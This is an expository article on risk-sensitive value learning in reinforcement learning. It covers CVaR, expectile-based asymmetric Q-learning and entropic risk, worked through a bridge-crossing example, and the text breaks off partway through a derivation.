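# Risk-Sensitive Value Learning in Reinforcement Learning: Distributional Critics, Critic Ensembles and Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning

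## Returns, risk measures and two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Each action brings a number, the reward, and the standard algorithms search for the behaviour that earns the most reward on average. This is usually the right goal for a board game, but it may not be for a robot, a treatment plan or an investment portfolio, because behaviour that does well on average can still lead to rare disasters. Risk-sensitive value learning is the study of algorithms that give bad outcomes more weight than the average does.

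An agent must cross a valley once per episode, by road or by bridge. The road always gives a return of 1. The bridge gives a return of 2, but with probability 0.05 it collapses and gives −10. The bridge's average return is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × (−10) = 1.4, so an agent that maximises average return takes the bridge, which collapses on one trip in twenty on average. Whether that is a mistake depends on what a collapse means to the people who built the agent. The example shows both difficulties of the subject: the agent may accept a risk it knows about, and it may not know about the risk at all until it has crossed the bridge often enough.

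### What an action is worth

At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. The probabilities of r and s′ depend only on s and a (researchers call this model a Markov decision process). The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy, π. What it collects from some moment to the end of the episode is the return,

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

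where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return is a random quantity: the same policy, started twice from the same state, can earn 2 one day and −10 the next. Some authors, such as García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the word for the expected value of this sum. The difference matters, because risk-sensitive learning is concerned with exactly the part of R that averaging removes.

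The action value Q is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on. The Bellman equation splits it into the immediate reward and the value of whatever comes next:

Q^π(s, a) = E[r + γ Q^π(s′, π(s′))]

Under the best possible policy the next action is always the one with the highest value, so a maximum takes the place of π:

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)]

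An agent does not know the probabilities behind these expectations. Q-learning gets round the problem by nudging an estimate after every step the agent experiences:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η δ, with δ = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here η is a small learning rate, and δ, the temporal-difference error, is the value implied by the latest step minus the old estimate. On the bridge the episode ends after one action, so δ is the reward minus the estimate. If the estimate is 1.4, a safe crossing gives δ = 0.6 and a collapse gives δ = −11.4. Safe crossings are nineteen times as common, and 19 × 0.6 = 11.4, so the updates cancel on average. The estimate therefore stays near the mean reward of 1.4, which does not show that a collapse is possible.

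In larger problems, a neural network replaces the table of values. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) describes the common version, the deep Q-network. Training reduces the square of δ, and a frozen copy of the network, refreshed at intervals, supplies the value of the next state. A function that estimates the return in this way is called a critic. Actor-critic methods add a separate network for the policy, called the actor, and training shifts the actor towards actions that the critic scores highly. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), covers both these methods and Q-learning. In both, the critic's estimates guide behaviour, so a designer who wants a more cautious agent can start by changing what the critic estimates.

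### Measuring the risk of a return

A risk measure turns the whole distribution of R into one number, as the mean does, but with a different emphasis. The oldest is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For the bridge it is 0.95 × (2 − 1.4)² + 0.05 × (−10 − 1.4)² = 6.84, and for the road it is zero. Designers usually subtract some multiple of the variance from the mean. However, this penalizes outcomes above the mean as much as those equally far below it. If the bridge's outcomes were mirrored around the mean, so that it paid 0.8 on most days and 12.8 on one day in twenty, the mean would still be 1.4 and the variance still 6.84, although the new bridge would have no bad outcome worth worrying about.

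Value at risk is a one-sided risk measure. At level α, it is the α-quantile of the return R, which is the lowest value x for which R ≤ x with probability at least α. For the bridge, it is −10 at levels up to 0.05 and 2 at every higher level. An agent that maximises value at risk at level 0.1 therefore takes the bridge, and would still take it if a collapse gave a return of −10,000 instead of −10.

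Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, repairs this by averaging over the tail. CVaR at level α is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. The worst tenth of bridge crossings consists half of collapses and half of ordinary crossings, so CVaR at 0.1 is (−10 + 2)/2 = −4. When a probability lump straddles the boundary of the tail, as it does here, a formula helps. Lim and Malik, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, give the standard one:

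CVaR_α(R) = max over s of { s − (1/α) E[(s − R)₊] }

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The maximum sits at the α-quantile. For the bridge and any level above 0.05 that is s = 2. A collapse falls short of 2 by 12, with probability 0.05, so the expected shortfall is 0.6 and CVaR comes to 2 − 0.6/α. At α = 1 this is the mean, 1.4. At α = 0.6 it is exactly 1, the value of the road. Below 0.6 it is lower still, down to −10 at α = 0.05, where it stays. An agent that maximises CVaR thus picks the road at every level below 0.6, which is a rather mild degree of caution: it ignores only the best 40 per cent of outcomes.

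CVaR also equals the lowest mean that reweighting the outcomes can produce when no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/α. At α = 0.1, the collapse probability can grow tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5, which gives the bridge a mean of −4, equal to its CVaR.

The entropic risk measure of a return R is −(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)]. When β is positive, the exponential gives low returns more weight in the average, which makes the agent risk-averse. The logarithm converts the average back into units of reward, so the result is a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed return that the agent would accept in place of the random one. As β approaches zero, the measure approaches the mean return.

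The most cautious measure is the worst case, the lowest return that can occur. For the bridge it is −10, and it would still be −10 if the bridge collapsed only once in a million crossings. García and Fernández reproduce an example of Heger's in which this criterion looks sensible. One policy has a mean return 1 point higher than another's, around 311 against 310, but its worst return is about 44, while the other policy never returns less than 310. They also report that Gaskett tested a worst-case version of Q-learning in a world with a cliff and random disturbances, and found it extremely pessimistic.

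| Measure | Road | Bridge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1.4 | Bridge |
| Variance (lower is better) | 0 | 6.84 | Road |
| Value at risk at 0.1 | 1 | 2 | Bridge |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 1 | −4 | Road |
| Entropic measure, β = 0.1 | 1 | about 0.90 | Road |
| Worst case | 1 | −10 | Road |

Several of these measures belong to one family, which Mortensen and Talebi (2026) study in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. The value of an uncertain return R is the largest value of η + E[u(R − η)] over all sure amounts η, where u is a concave utility (this η is not the learning rate). Different choices of u yield CVaR, the entropic measure and the mean-variance criterion. The worst case also belongs to the family, with a u that assigns minus infinity to any shortfall. Mortensen and Talebi prove that when u takes infinite values, no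 algorithm can guarantee a good answer from a fixed number of samples, even with a simulator to query at will. For example, a sound bridge and one that collapses once in a billion crossings differ by 12 in their worst case, but no realistic number of crossings would distinguish them. CVaR is learnable, but the number of samples needed in their setting grows as 1/α², so halving the level α requires roughly four times as many. Their setting uses nested risk, which applies the measure again at every step, whereas static risk applies it once to the total return. The two coincide on the one-step bridge.

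Notation varies across this literature. Lim and Malik use α for the share of outcomes in the tail, so a smaller α means more caution. They apply it to returns, where the bad tail is the lower one. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, write τ for the same share but apply it to losses, where the bad tail is the upper one. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) instead uses a confidence level β, the share of the cost distribution that lies before the tail begins, so β = 0.9 in that paper corresponds to α = 0.1. For the entropic measure, *R2L* (2025) treats positive β as risk-averse and negative β as risk-seeking, in line with the formula above. Writing exp(βR) in place of exp(−βR), and flipping the sign in front to match, reverses these meanings.

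### Randomness and ignorance

All the numbers in the table assume that the agent knows the bridge collapses with probability 0.05. The agent cannot control whether a particular crossing goes wrong, and more experience will not change that. This randomness in the environment is called aleatoric uncertainty. An agent that has crossed only a few times also does not know the probability of collapse. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more crossings reduce it. García and Fernández call the two kinds inherent uncertainty and parameter uncertainty.

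The two kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. Suppose the agent crosses the bridge ten times. With probability 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60, it sees no collapse, and the distribution it estimates from that record is a certain payment of 2. The CVaR of a certain 2 is 2 at every level, so the agent crosses again however cautious its risk measure is. In the reweighting view, CVaR at α = 0.1 multiplies the probability of disaster by up to ten, but the agent's estimate of that probability is zero, so it stays zero.

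Löhr and colleagues demonstrated this failure in a small driving task. A short route to the goal crosses three hazard cells and has a higher expected reward than a longer, safe detour, but about 27 per cent of drives along it end in a crash. The planner learns from a fixed dataset that covers the safe cells well but contains only k observations of each hazard cell. A planner that maximised expected reward always drove through the hazards. A planner that minimised CVaR of the loss under its best single estimate did the same as long as the data contained no crashes. Their proposed planner keeps a credal set, meaning every crash probability that explains the data reasonably well, and plans against the worst of them. It never crashed at any value of k.

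The same construction applies to the bridge. After ten crossings without a collapse, the likelihood of a collapse probability p is (1 − p)¹⁰ times that of a probability of zero. If the agent keeps every p for which this ratio is at least 0.05, it must allow for values up to about 0.26. At 0.26 the bridge has a mean return of about −1.1, so the agent prefers the road even without a risk measure. After thousands of crossings the range narrows to around 0.05, and the choice again depends on the agent's attitude to known risk. An agent that maximises the mean then takes the bridge, while one that maximises CVaR at 0.1 takes the road. Caution about unknown probabilities and caution about known risk are set separately, and even an extreme setting of one does not replace the other. The credal planner also benefits from having been told that crashes are possible and how bad they are. Its set does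 not cover disasters that nobody put in the model.

Mathematically, a risk measure can be applied to epistemic as well as aleatoric uncertainty. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats the unknown transition probabilities as random and applies a risk measure to the resulting return. So when a method uses CVaR, it helps to know which distribution the tail belongs to.

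An agent can also explore the unknown instead of avoiding it. Charpentier and colleagues describe states with high epistemic uncertainty as promising places to explore, because the agent learns something by visiting them. A state with high aleatoric uncertainty may be uninformative or dangerous, and more visits don't change that. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020) built an agent on this distinction in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For each action, the agent subtracts a multiple of the aleatoric standard deviation from the estimated mean, then draws a random value around the result, with a spread set by the epistemic uncertainty. It takes the action with the highest draw. The agent therefore sometimes tries a poorly known action because its draw is high, while a well-known action with variable returns is penalized with little chance of a high draw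 to offset it.

To do this, the agent needs separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which Clements and colleagues show are easy to confuse. They train several networks to output quantiles of the return. They measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the networks disagree about the same quantile, and aleatoric uncertainty by the spread across quantiles after averaging over networks. The spread within a single network mixes the two, because a network trained on little data gets its quantiles wrong, and these errors look like randomness in the environment.

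### Failures during training and after it

Whether an agent should explore the bridge or avoid it depends on how much harm a collapse does during learning. A collapse in a simulator wastes only computing time, but crossing a real bridge is as dangerous during learning as it is afterwards. An agent that makes a hundred trial crossings of the real bridge before settling permanently on the road will go through five collapses on average, even though its final policy is perfectly safe.

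García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as covering constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", which allows methods that protect only one phase. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls for safety in both phases. Safety after training depends on how often and how badly the final policy fails, while safety during training depends on how many failures occur before that policy is reached. Safety during training is harder to provide because, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, an agent that does not know the dynamics of its environment explores with every action, even when exploration is not intended.

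Clements and colleagues measured the difference on a grid of two rows by five, with a reward of 10 at the goal, a penalty of 1 per step and a cliff. On the ledge, a gust of wind knocks the agent off with probability 0.05. The ledge route has an expected return of 4.8 and the inland route a certain return of 4, so this is the bridge example with a few more steps. A standard agent that learned quantiles but maximised the mean, and explored by occasional random moves, fell most often over 30 training runs, partly because it took the ledge route and partly because of the random moves. Two risk-averse variants both ended up on the inland route, so a test of only their final policies would have found them equally safe. During training, however, the variant that estimated aleatoric uncertainty from the spread within a single network overestimated it, took longer to identify the safe route and fell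 more often than the other.

Changing the objective also changes exploration, as García and Fernández note, because the agent acts on its estimates while it is still forming them. The three main families of methods change different parts of learning. Risk penalties and risk-sensitive Q-learning change the reward or the size of the update, so that a bad surprise moves the estimate further than a good one of the same size. Distributional critics learn the probabilities of the different returns instead of their mean, which lets the agent rank the road and the bridge by CVaR or any other risk measure. Critic ensembles train several critics on the same task and lower the estimate wherever they disagree, which makes the agent less likely to choose actions it has little experience with.

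## Risk penalties in the reward and asymmetric Q-learning updates

The simplest way to make an agent cautious is to change the reward and leave the learning algorithm as it is. Suppose the designer of the bridge agent adds a penalty c for every collapse, so that a collapse gives −10 − c. The bridge's average return becomes 1.4 − 0.05c, which drops below the road's return of 1 once c exceeds 8. The agent still maximises an average, but bad outcomes now lower that average more.

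The charge c determines how much risk the agent accepts. If the bridge collapses with probability p, crossing it returns 2 − p(12 + c) on average, so the agent crosses whenever p is below 1/(12 + c). This threshold is 1/12, or about 0.083, with no charge and falls to 1/1000 with a charge of 988.

A simple bound helps in choosing the penalty c. The most an agent can gain by sometimes failing is the best average return of any policy minus the best average return of a policy that never fails. Under the optimal policy, the expected penalty cannot exceed this gain, because otherwise the agent would do better never to fail. The probability of failure is therefore at most the gain divided by c. For the bridge, the gain is 0.4, so a penalty of 40 guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.01.

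In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) prove a bound of this kind for agents that must keep an accumulated cost, such as the energy an electric car has used, below a limit. They add the cost so far to the state, because which actions are still safe depends on it, and penalise every episode that goes over the limit. With an infinite penalty, the best policy never exceeds the limit, but in practice they lower the penalty during training to avoid excessive caution.

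The bound applies to the optimal policy, not to failures during learning. A penalty has no effect until the agent has experienced a collapse, and a very large one can prevent the agent from learning the task. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) reports the latter problem in simulated cars trained to turn left across traffic and to merge onto a highway. The penalty for a collision was 50 points, the reward for completing the manoeuvre was between 10 and 60 depending on its speed, and a car that never completed it got 0. With larger collision penalties, such as 1,000, the cars often did not attempt the manoeuvre.

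The reward formula may explain this. A manoeuvre that takes 50 steps earns about 28 points. Ignoring discounting, the expected reward for an attempt is positive if the risk of collision is below 36 per cent with the original penalty, or below 2.8 per cent with the larger penalty. A car early in training probably cannot drive that safely, so it gets a higher reward by waiting.

### The variance of the return

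Unlike a failure charge, a variance penalty doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what counts as a failure. The agent maximises the mean of the return minus λ times its variance, where λ is a positive weight. For the bridge, this objective equals 1.4 − 6.84λ, so the agent switches to the road when λ exceeds about 0.058.

Building this penalty into the reward by subtracting λ times the variance of each step's reward gives the wrong answer when rewards at different steps are correlated, because their variances then don't add up to the variance of the return. Suppose there is no discounting and a coin flip decides whether the agent receives +1 and then −1, or −1 and then +1. The reward at each step has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the two variances add up to 2, but the return is always 0 and its variance is 0. If the coin flip instead decides between +1 twice and −1 twice, the two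 variances still add up to 2, but the return is 2 or −2 and its variance is 4. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) lists the volatility of rewards as a separate criterion from variance-related measures of risk.

To get the variance of the return, the agent can learn a second quantity next to Q, the average of the squared return. Write R = r + γR′, where R′ is the return from the next state on. Squaring gives R² = r² + 2γrR′ + γ²R′². Taking averages, and writing M(s, a) for the average of R², leads to a Bellman equation for the second moment:

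M^π(s, a) = E[r² + 2γ r Q^π(s′, π(s′)) + γ² M^π(s′, π(s′))]

The variance is then M − Q². The bridge ends after one step, so M is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 100 = 8.8, and the variance is 8.8 − 1.4² = 6.84, as before. In the first coin example, an agent that has just received +1 is in a state with Q = −1 and M = 1, so the terms add up to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The sum of per-step variances leaves out the middle term, which here cancels the other two. Tang and colleagues derive the corresponding equation for the variance itself and use it to train a critic with two outputs, a mean and a variance.

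This equation evaluates a fixed policy. Finding the best policy is harder, because the best action in a state can depend on what the agent has already earned. Suppose a coin flip gives the agent +1 or −1. After −1 it always gets 1 back. After +1 it can either stop or throw the 1 away. If it stops, its total return is 1 or 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it throws the 1 away, the total is always 0. With λ above 2, planning to throw the 1 away scores higher at the start of the episode. Once the coin has landed on +1, though, both outcomes are certain and stopping is better. Q-learning assumes that the best action is the same whether it is judged from the start of the episode or from the current state, so adding a maximum over actions to the equation does not solve the problem.

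### Learning from the worst observation

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the average with the worst case and gave a version of Q-learning for it. He wrote it for costs. In terms of rewards, as Tosatto (2018), in the lecture slides *Risk Aware RL*, presents it, the update is

Q(s, a) ← min{ Q(s, a), r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) }

The update uses no learning rate and no averaging. The estimate can only move down, so it has to start above the true worst-case value. Suppose the estimate for the bridge starts at 5. The first safe crossing lowers it to 2, and further safe crossings leave it there. The first collapse lowers it to −10, where it stays even if ten thousand safe crossings follow.

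Noise in the rewards makes this worse. Suppose the road's reward is 1, but the sensor that measures it adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary Q-learning averages the noise out. Under Heger's update, the estimate is the lowest reading so far, which is on average about −1.5 after 100 trips and −2.2 after 1,000. It never converges, and one faulty reading of −100 would fix the estimate at −100.

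If every entry in a table of values starts above its true worst-case value and the agent observes rewards exactly, no entry can fall too low, because every target is also at least as high as the true value. A neural network lacks this protection because it shares weights between states, so training on one state shifts the estimates for others, sometimes below their true values. An update that takes the minimum then keeps these errors and spreads them to the states that lead there.

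Gaskett, whose test of worst-case Q-learning near a cliff produced such pessimistic behaviour, proposed a compromise that García and Fernández describe in their survey. It mixes the best and the worst next action in the target, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

r + γ [ (1 − w) max_a′ Q(s′, a′) + w min_a′ Q(s′, a′) ]

At w = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. For larger w, the values converge to the average return if, at every later step, an opponent takes over with probability w and picks the worst action. For example, if an agent at the edge of a cliff can walk on, which is worth 5, or step off, which is worth −10, then with w = 0.2 reaching the edge is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−10) = 2.

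This caution makes sense for an agent that might step off, for example because it still explores with random moves, but it does not protect against randomness in the environment. The bridge episode ends after the crossing, so there is no next action to mix in, and the bridge's estimate stays at 1.4 for any value of w.

### Weighting bad surprises more heavily

Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a single parameter that runs from the average to the worst case. They worked at Siemens, and one of their motivating problems was how to invest money without taking on too much risk. Their parameter is κ, a number between −1 and 1. The idea is to keep the temporal-difference error δ of ordinary Q-learning but to scale it differently depending on its sign. In the form that Mihatsch and Neuneier used in 2002, the update is

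Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η (1 − κ) δ when δ is positive

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η (1 + κ) δ when δ is zero or negative

At κ = 0, the update is ordinary Q-learning. At κ = 0.5, an outcome that is worse than expected moves the estimate three times as far as one that is better than expected by the same amount.

On the bridge, the estimate q stops moving on average when the upward and downward pushes balance. A safe crossing has probability 0.95 and an error of 2 − q, while a collapse has probability 0.05 and an error of −10 − q. The balance is therefore

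0.95 (1 − κ)(2 − q) = 0.05 (1 + κ)(q + 10)

and solving for q gives

q = (1.4 − 2.4κ) / (1 − 0.9κ)

At κ = 0.5, q is 0.2/0.55, or about 0.36. The road is worth 1, and q equals 1 when κ = 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27. The agent prefers the road at every κ above that.

Scaling the errors by 1 − κ and 1 + κ gives the same value as multiplying the odds of a collapse by (1 + κ)/(1 − κ) and then taking the ordinary mean. At κ = 0.5 the odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, so the agent values the bridge as if it collapsed with probability 3/22, or about 0.14.

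| κ | Effective probability of collapse | Value of the bridge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.40 | Bridge |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 1.12 | Bridge |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.36 | Road |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | −4.00 | Road |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | −8.95 | Road |

As κ approaches 1, the value approaches the worst case, −10. At κ = 0.9 it equals the bridge's CVaR at level 0.1, because both measures raise the probability of a collapse from 0.05 to 0.5. In general, the two measures differ.

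Statisticians call the solution of such a balance an expectile. The expectile of R at level τ is the number e for which

τ E[(R − e)₊] = (1 − τ) E[(e − R)₊]

and the update above corresponds to τ = (1 − κ)/2. The mean is the expectile at level 0.5, and κ = 0.5 gives the expectile at level 0.25. A quantile depends only on how often outcomes fall on either side of it, whereas an expectile also depends on how far away they fall. If a collapse gave −10,000 instead of −10, value at risk at level 0.1 would still be 2, while the estimate at κ = 0.5 would drop to about −1,362.

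This method is attractive because it adds almost no overhead. The agent needs no model of the environment, and each update takes one extra multiplication. Neuneier and Mihatsch point out that it also doesn't require transformed rewards or a larger set of states. By contrast, a variance penalty requires learning a second quantity, and the penalties of Jiang and colleagues require including a running total of costs in the state.

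### Other utilities, and a test on people

Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the two slopes are one case of a broader method. They pass the temporal-difference error through an increasing utility function u and subtract a constant x₀:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ u(δ) − x₀ ]

The estimate converges to the value at which the average of u(δ) equals x₀. Setting u(x) = x and x₀ = 0 gives the ordinary mean. A piecewise-linear u with a bend at zero gives the method of Mihatsch and Neuneier, and an exponential u gives the entropic risk measure. A concave u makes the agent risk-averse, meaning that it prefers to spread its resources over two gambles.

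Shen and colleagues also proved that the estimates converge to the solution with probability one if the numbers of states and actions are finite, the slope of u stays between two positive constants, and the learning rates for each state and action add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A learning rate of one divided by the number of visits meets the last condition. The bent line meets the slope condition for every κ strictly between −1 and 1. At κ = 1 the slope for positive errors is zero, so good surprises have no effect and the theorem no longer applies. Exponential and power functions also violate the slope condition, so Shen and colleagues truncate or approximate them.

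The learning-rate condition implies that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. For the bridge agent, this means crossing the bridge and having it collapse infinitely many times. The theorem guarantees that the agent's values converge to the correct ones, but not that the agent avoids collapses while learning them.

Shen and colleagues tested how well their method describes human behaviour. Thirty people played a game in which they invested between 0 and 3 euros in a fictional stock, making three linked decisions in each of 80 rounds. Bold investments led along the path with the highest and most variable return, which averaged 90 per round. Consistently cautious investments led to an average loss of 9.75. Seventeen players mostly took the most profitable path, six took the losing one, and seven showed no clear preference.

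The researchers then fitted three learning models to each player's choices and compared them using a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, with lower scores being better. Relative to ordinary Q-learning, applying the utility to each reward lowered the score by 23, while applying it to the temporal-difference error lowered it by 500. For most players, the fitted curve was risk-averse for positive errors and risk-seeking for negative ones, which matches a well-known pattern in behavioural economics. This is good evidence that people weight surprises unevenly, but it doesn't show that a machine using the same update would be safer. The fitted curves would be a strange choice for safety because they make the learner less cautious about losses.

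A later variant, from *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang et al., 2021), uses a smooth S-shaped function to respond to whether the estimate is above or below the target. For independent samples from a normal distribution, it estimates a certainty equivalent that depends on the mean and variance, neither of which needs to be known in advance. This result does not cover the bridge returns, which are far from normally distributed because of their rare large loss.

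### Surprises that come from the critic

A temporal-difference error comes both from the randomness of the step the agent has just taken and from the critic, whose estimates of the current and next states may both be wrong. An update that weights errors by their sign alone cannot separate these two sources.

In a deterministic environment, the critic's estimate of the next state can still fluctuate during training. If this makes the target too high by 1 half the time and too low by 1 otherwise, ordinary Q-learning averages the errors to zero. With weights of 1 − κ on positive TD errors and 1 + κ on negative ones, the estimate's bias e settles where (1 − κ)(1 − e) = (1 + κ)(1 + e), which gives e = −κ. At κ = 0.5 the agent underestimates the step by 0.5, although the step carries no risk. If this happens at every step of a long episode with γ = 0.99, the shortfalls add up to as much as 0.5/(1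 − 0.99) = 50.

In a table with shrinking learning rates, the critic's errors eventually disappear, and so does this unwarranted caution. This is not guaranteed with a neural network. The asymmetric update is easy to add to a deep Q-network by multiplying the squared error by 1 + κ when the target is below the estimate and by 1 − κ when it is above. But the proof by Shen and colleagues does not extend to networks, and a larger κ also amplifies any instability the network already has. Two recent papers on risk-sensitive value learning use exponential utility instead. Granados and Pacheco use it for deep actor-critic agents, and *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026) uses it for tables.

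κ does not make an agent more cautious before it has experienced a disaster. Suppose the agent starts with estimates of 0, a learning rate of 0.1 and κ = 0.5. Ten safe crossings raise its estimate for the bridge to 0.80, compared with 1.30 under ordinary Q-learning. Ten trips along the road raise the road's estimate to only 0.40, so the agent still prefers the bridge. The asymmetric weights have slowed learning from better-than-expected outcomes equally on both routes.

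*Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Law, 2005) instead introduces caution when the agent chooses actions. Unlike the asymmetric update, this method needs a model of the environment, which the agent either learns or is given. The agent rates each action's risk by how unpredictable its outcomes are and how much immediate reward it should bring, then combines this rating with the action's long-term value to choose what to do. In experiments on small grids with cliffs, this led in some settings to better results during learning than standard random exploration.

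### One step and many steps

The asymmetric update takes the expectile of one step's reward plus the next state's value, which is itself an expectile. Even with a perfect critic, the result is therefore a nested risk, not the expectile of the episode's total return. Shen and colleagues write their objective in this nested form. The two are the same on the one-step bridge, but over a long episode the difference can reverse the agent's choice.

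With κ = 0.3, a single bridge crossing is worth about 0.93, slightly less than the road. If an episode consists of 100 crossings without discounting, with a new bridge after every collapse, each bridge crossing adds 0.93 to the nested value. Always taking the bridge is then worth about 93 and always taking the road is worth 100, so the agent stays on the road. But good and bad luck largely cancel over 100 crossings. The total return from the bridge has a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of about 26, and its expectile at the same level is about 133. An agent that applied the expectile once, to the total, would take the bridge. So would the original agent if the environment gave the whole sum as a single reward at the end. The same κ therefore produces different degrees of caution depending on how the designer divides the task into steps.

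An advantage of nested risk over the variance penalty is that the best plan from the start of the episode remains the best plan later, so the agent can choose its actions state by state, as in ordinary Q-learning. Nested risk also gives the right answer for the coin flip that pays +1 and −1 in either order. Both targets are 0, so there is no surprise to penalize.

Some researchers therefore choose nested risk deliberately. Kose and Ruszczynski (2020), in *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods*, proved that their temporal-difference methods for nested risk measures converge with probability one, and tried them on a complex transportation problem. Ruszczynski and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning With Markov Risk Measures And Multipattern Risk Approximation*, bound how much an agent loses while learning with a Q-learning method that describes states by their features. The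 bound grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, but it also contains the factor N^H, where N is the number of outcomes in each batch of samples and H is the number of steps in an episode. With batches of two and episodes of 20 steps, that factor exceeds a million. Actual losses may be far smaller, but the bound gives a designer little assurance for long episodes.

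## Exponential utility and the entropic risk measure

With the asymmetric update, the same κ produces more or less caution depending on how the designer divides a task into steps. The entropic risk measure, −(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)], avoids this dependence when there is no discounting. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the measure satisfies its own Bellman equation.

### A Bellman equation that multiplies

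Write Z(s, a) for the average of exp(−βR) after action a in state s. Without discounting, R = r + R′, where R′ is the return from the next state on, so exp(−βR) is exp(−βr) times exp(−βR′). Taking averages gives

Z^π(s, a) = E[exp(−βr) Z^π(s′, π(s′))]

A high return means a small exponential, so the best policy picks the action with the smallest Z:

Z*(s, a) = E[exp(−βr) min_a′ Z*(s′, a′)]

Z is 1 at the end of an episode, and the certainty equivalent of an action is −(1/β) log Z. This line of work goes back to Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). For tasks of finite length, they used value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. For tasks without an end, they gave a procedure for finding the stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) with the highest certainty equivalent per step.

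Reward already earned multiplies the Z of every available action by the same factor, so it does not change which action is best. The best plan at the start therefore stays the best later. In the earlier coin-flip example, an agent that penalises variance may plan to throw away a reward of 1 to make its total more predictable. An entropic agent never does this, because throwing away 1 multiplies Z by exp(β), which is greater than 1. According to Sladky's *Risk Sensitive and Mean Variance Optimality in Markov Decision Processes*, only linear and exponential utilities separate past rewards from future ones in this way.

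The static and nested versions of the measure also give the same value. At β = 0.1, one bridge crossing is worth 0.90 and 100 independent crossings are worth 90, whether the designer applies the measure once to the total or again at every step. The road is worth 100, so the agent stays on it. Unlike an agent that applies an expectile to the total, it does not value each crossing more highly when good and bad luck can cancel over many crossings.

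Howard and Matheson's methods need to know the transition probabilities. In 2002 Mihatsch and Neuneier still saw no obvious way to learn without them under exponential utility, which was one reason why they transformed the temporal-difference errors instead. In the same year, Borkar (2002), in *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control*, supplied such an algorithm. In a task that never ends, each further step multiplies Z by about the same factor λ, and the equation becomes

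λ Z(s, a) = E[exp(−βr) min_a′ Z(s′, a′)]

The certainty equivalent per step is −(1/β) log λ. A learning rule that ignored λ would let its estimates grow or shrink without limit. Borkar's rule, written here for rewards, divides by the estimate for one fixed state and action (s₀, a₀), which converges to λ:

Z(s, a) ← Z(s, a) + η [ exp(−βr) min_a′ Z(s′, a′) / Z(s₀, a₀) − Z(s, a) ]

He proved that it converges with probability one when the number of states is finite. The one-step bridge does not need the division. At β = 0.1, the target is 0.819 after a safe crossing and 2.718 after a collapse. The estimate converges to their probability-weighted average, 0.914, which corresponds to a certainty equivalent of 0.90.

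### The bridge and the adversary

| β | Value of the bridge | Effective probability of collapse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.19 | 0.088 | Bridge |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.149 | Road |
| 0.5 | −4.10 | 0.955 | Road |
| 1 | −7.00 | 0.9999 | Road |

The agent switches to the road at a β of about 0.085. For small β, the entropic measure is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance, and the two are equal if the return is normally distributed. For the bridge at β = 0.1, the mean-variance formula gives 1.06, which favours the bridge, but the entropic value is 0.90, which favours the road, because the entropic measure also depends on how lopsided the outcomes are. The right size for β depends on the scale of the rewards, so a designer who starts counting them in cents instead of dollars has to divide β by 100.

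The effective probabilities in the table come from a second way of writing the measure. Let P be the true distribution of the return and Q any alternative distribution (not an action value here). Then

−(1/β) log E_P[exp(−βR)] = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + (1/β) KL(Q‖P) }

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average under Q of log(Q/P). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

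To prove the identity, define a tilted distribution P* that multiplies the probability of each return R by exp(−βR) and then rescales the results to add up to one. Writing out the divergence of Q from P* gives

KL(Q‖P*) = KL(Q‖P) + β E_Q[R] + log E_P[exp(−βR)]

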